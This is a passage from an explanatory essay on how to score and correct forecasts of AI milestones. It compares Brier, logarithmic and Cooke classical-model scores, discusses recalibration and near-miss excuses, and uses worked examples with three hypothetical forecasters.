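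Finally, a correction can become outdated because forecasters learn. Todd writes that by the end of 2025 he had corrected his two main mistakes, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. A reader who kept adjusting them for the old errors would correct them twice. If forecaster A became well calibrated and gave 30% to milestones that happen 30% of the time, the old rule would raise the 30% to 75%, and the expected Brier score on them would worsen from 0.21 to 0.42.

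Published dates can lead to the same mistake. AI 2027 used its authors' most likely dates, and their medians were already later. Stretching the scenario's dates by a factor of 1.54 may be reasonable, but stretching the medians by the same factor would partly repeat an allowance for delay that they already include.

Calibeating adjusts slowly when a forecaster stops being biased. Suppose A's next ten 40% forecasts are accurate and four of the milestones happen. The record for "40%" is then 13 out of 20, so the method would still replace A's next 40% forecast with 65%. Giving less weight to old outcomes speeds up the adjustment but makes the effective record even smaller. If forecasters announced when they changed their methods, an analyst could start a new record from that date.

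## Which score to use for which purpose

Forecasters A and C sorted the twenty milestones identically, and a correction can turn either one's probabilities into the same 90% and 10%. Whether they deserve the same score depends on what the score is for. Someone running a competition wants to rank forecasters, someone building a combined forecast wants to know whose information to include, and a planner wants to know whether to act on a probability as stated. C finishes last in a competition but ties with A as a source for a combined forecast. The best forecaster for the planner depends on how high a probability she needs before she acts.

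### Ranking, combining and acting

A competition needs a proper score, such as the Brier score, computed from the probabilities forecasters stated, with everyone scored on the same questions. A wins with 0.215, ahead of B with 0.240 and C with 0.335. The ranking should also include naive forecasts, because even the winner may be no better than a simple rule. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, which beats C. Collins argues that the experts in Tetlock's 2005 study should be compared with simple extrapolation, which outperformed them. For AI milestones, the organiser should write down the extrapolation before the forecasting period begins, since it is easy to find a trend that fits afterwards.

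Someone building a combined forecast can correct each forecaster's probabilities, so the stated numbers matter less than what the forecaster knows. The right measure is the Brier score after correction, computed on outcomes not used to fit the correction. Leaving out one milestone at a time, as in the earlier calculation for A, gives 0.111 for both A and C, and 0.296 for B, which is worse than B's uncorrected 0.240. B was already calibrated, so fitting a correction to twenty outcomes only added noise.

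The order of the steps matters too. Averaging the stated forecasts of A and C gives 30% and 10%, which score 0.27, worse than always saying 50%. Correcting both sets of forecasts with hindsight and then averaging them would have given 90% and 10%, which score 0.09. Tetlock and colleagues credit a rival of the Good Judgment Project in the IARPA tournament with showing that combining forecasts works best after such corrections. But C adds nothing to a combination that already includes A, because both sort the milestones in the same way.

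A planner who acts on the stated numbers has a different problem. Suppose being unprepared when a milestone arrives costs 10 units, and preparing costs 3 and prevents the whole loss. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the milestone has at least a 30% chance. A planner with this threshold acts on A's 40% but not on C's 20%, although both forecasts were for the same ten milestones, nine of which happened. The table gives the planner's total cost over all twenty milestones for this threshold and two others.

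| Cost of preparing | Threshold | Using A | Using B | Using C | Using A or C, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15% | 25 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 30% | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 5 | 50% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 60 |

An error in a probability matters to the planner only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold. At a threshold of 30%, A's forecasts are as useful as the corrected ones, even though half of them are 50 points too low. At 50%, A's forecasts lead the planner to prepare for none of the milestones, and B is the better guide despite barely being able to tell them apart. So the planner should check how often events happened when the forecaster gave them probabilities near the threshold, such as 20% to 40% for a threshold of 30%, though few records contain many such forecasts.

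A planner who knows a forecaster's record can also move the threshold for acting. Acting whenever C's forecast is 15% or more would have caught nine of the ten milestones that happened, with one false alarm. This is one reason Steyvers and others prefer AUC to the Brier score. Their approach makes it possible to estimate false-positive rates, and Tetlock and colleagues explain that decision makers can use these rates to work out the value of each option.

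The Brier score reflects the average of these costs across planners with different thresholds. Suppose that being unprepared when the milestone arrives costs 1 and preparing costs c, so a planner's threshold for preparing is c. If the milestone arrives, planners whose threshold is above the stated probability p fail to prepare and lose 1 − c more than necessary. If it does not arrive, planners whose threshold is below p waste c. The average loss over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 is (1 − p)²/2 if the milestone arrives and p²/2 if it does not, which is half the Brier score. The Brier score is therefore a sensible choice for anyone who does not know who will use the forecasts, but a planner who knows her own threshold can consider only the costs at that threshold.

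People who worry about catastrophes act on very low probabilities. The essayist Nassim Taleb has criticised superforecasting as a poor guide to extreme events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that the two research programmes are complementary. Theirs aims for high hit rates with few false positives, while Taleb's prioritises warning of systemic risk, even if that means many false alarms. In 2022, a planner who prepared for anything with at least a 5% chance would have acted on the experts' 8.6% forecast for the AI Olympiad gold medal but not on the superforecasters' 2.3%.

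### One score, two scores or a product

Foster and Hart argue that a proper score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who always says 50%. But the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart see expertise as the ability to sort days into groups with similar weather. For example, if rain nearly always lasts exactly two days, a forecaster who notices this can pick out days when the chance of rain is 90% and days when it is 10%.

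Scoring only the sorting and ignoring the probabilities would give a perfect score to any forecaster who never repeated a number, as Murphy's discrimination does. The Brier score avoids this by also counting the probabilities.

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, argue that rewarding honesty is different from rewarding quality. Proper scores such as the Brier score reward honesty, because forecasters expect to score best by stating what they believe. But if an expert gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses, the Brier score is 0.25 whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would show that the expert was badly wrong about the coin.

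Their second example has two experts who each make 1,000 rain forecasts, 100 at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first expert is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days in each group below 50% and on 99% of the days in each group above it. The second expert's probabilities are far from the real frequencies, but this expert has the better Brier score, 0.18 compared with 0.34 for the calibrated expert (0-to-2 form, where lower is better).

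The Brier score seems to rank the right expert higher here, although Nane and Cooke treat this ranking as a flaw. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would make the wrong choice on 250 days with the calibrated expert and on 10 days with the miscalibrated one. At any other threshold between 5% and 95%, followers of the miscalibrated expert would still get wet less often and carry fewer unnecessary umbrellas.

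The coin example is a better argument for reporting calibration and discrimination separately, as Tetlock did in 2005. In Murphy's split, the whole 0.25 is uncertainty with 50 heads and miscalibration with 100. Separate figures also show a forecaster what to improve. But they don't rank two forecasters when one is better calibrated and the other discriminates better, and they are noisier than the total on a short record, so a competition still needs a single score.

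Cooke's own method multiplies two measures instead of adding them up. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. For each unknown quantity, they state a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the highest figure, and 5% above that. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much as this expert did:

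calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ s ln(s/p))

Here N is the number of questions, p is the four expected shares, s is the four observed shares, and χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The other measure, informativeness, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower and does not depend on the answers. An expert's weight in the combined forecast is calibration times informativeness, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

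Suppose a forecaster gives percentiles for the arrival dates of ten AI milestones. Four arrive before the 5th percentile, five between the 5th percentile and the median, and one between the median and the 95th percentile. The sum in the formula is 0.73, and the calibration score is about 0.002. If the counts were one, five and four, the score would be 0.68. A forecaster with the first set of counts, who expected the milestones too late, would have to be more than 300 times as informative as one with the second set to get the same weight. Nane and Cooke note that informativeness changes slowly, and that an expert's ranges have to be roughly twice as wide to halve it.

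A study of whether Asian carp would invade Lake Erie shows how severe this can be. The figures below are for four of its eleven experts and come from *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*.

| Expert | Calibration | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.53 | 1.29 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 1.47 | 0.008 |
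| 6 | 0.000002 | 1.38 | 0.000003 |

Expert 3 was the most informative of the eleven experts but received almost no credit. The theory does not fix the cut-off for including experts, so analysts usually choose the one that gives the combined forecast the best score. In this study, that cut-off excluded everyone except Expert 4, whose judgments became the combined forecast.

The method has a reasonable record. According to the same supplement, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 45 of 62 studies on questions not used to set the weights. An earlier analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference. The 62-study comparison also judged the method by its own product score, which probably favours it. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, say that equal weights often do well when only a best estimate is needed, but performance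 weights are better for assessing uncertainty. The method also assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will do well on the real ones.

Nane and Cooke's data on 526 experts in 49 studies support choosing experts according to the purpose. How close an expert's medians came to the truth was almost unrelated to the expert's calibration score. When Nane and Cooke relied on the one expert in each study whose medians were closest, the typical error was 54%, compared with 84% for an equally weighted average. But the typical calibration score was only 0.02, compared with 0.29. They chose that expert with hindsight, so the error would be higher in practice. Still, someone who needs a single date for a milestone might do well to consult different experts from someone who needs a reliable range.

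Cooke's score suits AI milestones poorly for two reasons. It measures how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, not how large the miscalibration is. If the forecaster with the late dates had made the same proportion of errors on twenty milestones instead of ten, the calibration score would have fallen from 0.002 to about 0.000002. The formula also assumes the questions are independent. When milestones depend on the same pace of progress, one fast year could reduce a fairly good forecaster's weight to almost nothing.

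### Brier or logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower scores are better. The table compares the two on the 2022 tournament's question about an Olympiad gold medal, treated as a yes-or-no question that resolved yes.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
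|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Both groups have Brier scores close to 1, the worst possible, and the gap between them looks small. The logarithmic score separates them clearly because it has no upper limit. A forecaster who had said 0.1% would have scored 0.998 on the Brier score, hardly worse than the superforecasters, but 6.9 on the logarithmic score.

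The Brier and logarithmic scores would mostly rank forecasters the same way in the long run. If the superforecasters kept giving 2.3% to similar events and the other group kept giving 8.6%, the superforecasters would score better on the Brier score if fewer than 5.5% of the events happened, and on the logarithmic score if fewer than 4.8% did. A, B and C also rank in the same order on both, with logarithmic scores of 0.60, 0.67 and 0.90.

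The Brier score weights all of the planner's thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice when the forecasts concern unlikely disasters, where the difference between 2% and 0.1% could determine whether anyone prepares.

For a public tournament, the Brier score is more practical than the logarithmic score, because a single wrong forecast of 0% or 100% makes the logarithmic score infinite. In the Good Judgment Project, about one forecast in thirteen was 0% or 100%, and 16% of those were wrong. An organiser could treat anything below 1% as 1%, but then forecasters would get no credit for knowing that an event's probability was lower than 1%.

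### Credit for a biased forecaster

The best argument for crediting forecasters like A and C is that they have real information and their forecasts are easy to correct. If a competition ranked people only by raw Brier score, C would finish last, and the organiser might drop C despite C knowing much more than B about which milestones come first.

The main argument against it is that it weakens the incentive to state accurate probabilities. A correction fitted after the outcomes are known uses the stated probabilities only as labels, so A's 40% and 10%, C's 20% and 10%, and another forecaster's 2% and 1% would all get 0.09. A forecaster rewarded for that score could state dramatic probabilities to attract attention, or tiny ones to look sober, without getting a worse score, and readers who acted on the stated numbers would suffer the consequences.

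Fixing the correction in advance does not restore the incentive to state true beliefs. A's full correction turns a stated 28% into 70%, so if A believed that a milestone had a 70% chance, A would have to say 28% to get the best expected corrected score.

Designers of scoring systems try to discourage experts from gaming them. The analysts in the carp study could have searched for the weights that gave the best combined forecast. They decided against this because those weights would not generally have reflected how well each expert had done, and because they wanted to discourage gaming. Cooke's cut-off is meant to keep the product proper, at least over many questions.

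It seems best to reward forecasters by their raw scores and to use corrected scores only for deciding how to combine their forecasts. Whoever wrote the correction rule then gets the credit for any improvement it brings. Biased forecasters can still correct themselves. Foster and Hart point out that a forecaster can apply their method before publishing and announce the corrected number. If A did this successfully, A's raw score would improve and readers would get better probabilities.

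### Excuses and adjustments

Crediting biased forecasters also risks excusing failure. In the 2005 study, Tetlock asked experts to explain their failed forecasts and catalogued their defences. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven. Some experts argued that the test had been unfair, that an unlikely shock had intervened, that the event had almost happened, or that they were right but "off on timing". Others said that the future is hopelessly unpredictable, that they had made the right mistake given the stakes, or that they had been unlucky.

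Any of these defences can be true. The State of AI Report's 2018 prediction about access to Asian chip firms, for example, was off on timing, since it came true about four years later. But according to Collins, many experts claimed near misses for themselves, while almost none allowed them to rivals who had predicted something that didn't happen.

The defences also seem to have kept experts, especially hedgehogs, from learning from their failures. Tetlock compared how much experts changed their views with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. LeCompte reports that after a wrong forecast, hedgehogs moved 19% of the required amount and foxes 59%. After a correct one, hedgehogs moved 80% and foxes 60%.

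Tetlock still tested several of the defences by building them into the scores. Adjusting for question difficulty helped foxes as well as hedgehogs, so the gap remained. Extra credit for bold forecasts that came true did not make up for the bold ones that failed. Adjusting for forecasters' claims that they had made the right mistake did not close the gap either. Partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more, because they had more misses, but LeCompte reports that only implausibly large amounts would have eliminated the foxes' lead.

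Some of these adjustments also make the score improper. Suppose an organiser thinks that missing a milestone is worse than a false alarm, and triples the squared error whenever a milestone happens. A forecaster who believes that a milestone has a 30% chance would then get the best expected score by saying 56%. It is better to let the planner account for how serious each error is, by setting a lower threshold for acting, which doesn't distort anyone's forecast.

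Giving partial credit for near misses biases comparisons between forecasters unless the grader applies it to all of them. Suppose a milestone due by the end of 2026 arrives in January 2027, and the grader counts it as 0.8 of a success. The squared error of a forecaster who gave it 90% falls from 0.81 to 0.01. The same rule should raise the error of a forecaster who gave it 10% from 0.01 to 0.49. Forecasting dates and scoring them with the CRPS is cleaner, because everyone gets credit for being close and nobody has to decide what counts as a near miss.

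Recalibration is open to the same suspicion, because a critic can fairly say that almost any record looks good after enough adjustments. Multiplying a forecaster's dates by 1.54 is a numerical version of the "off on timing" defence, and one correction chosen with hindsight improves C's score from 0.335 to 0.09.

A correction deserves credit only if someone specified it before the outcomes were known. Tetlock and colleagues similarly recommend that rival camps in scientific disputes agree, before seeing the data, on how much each result should change their confidence. An analyst who wants credit for correcting A should publish the rule, the questions it covers and the date, then apply the rule to all of those questions.

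An analyst who publishes a rule in advance risks being shown wrong, unlike one who makes excuses afterward. For instance, fully correcting A's forecasts improves the expected score if new milestones happen about as often as the old ones did, but makes it much worse if A's original forecasts were right.

### A model score report

A report on A, B and C could present the scores for each purpose side by side:

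| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranking** | | | |
| Brier score as stated (always 50%: 0.25) | 0.215 | 0.240 | 0.335 |
| Logarithmic score (always 50%: 0.69) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| **Diagnosis** | | | |
| Bias | −25 points | 0 | −35 points |
| Miscalibration | 0.125 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Discrimination | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| **Combining** | | | |
| Brier score after correction, leaving out one milestone at a time | 0.111 | 0.296 | 0.111 |
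| **Acting** | | | |
| Planner's cost at a 30% threshold (perfect foresight: 30) | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **Next period** | | | |
| Correction fixed in advance | 40% becomes 71% | None | 20% becomes 60% |

The report should also give the number of milestones, how many of them AI systems reached in time, and a rough effective number of questions. Here, ten of the twenty milestones happened, and with an average correlation of 0.3 the twenty count as only about three independent questions, so the last row uses half of the fitted correction. It leaves the 10% forecasts of A and C unchanged.

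The half correction would be enough for the planner. It raises A's and C's higher forecasts above all three thresholds in the earlier example, so she would make the same choices as with the full correction. At the end of the next period, the analyst should score the stated and corrected forecasts on the new milestones and publish both results, including any case in which the correction made the score worse.
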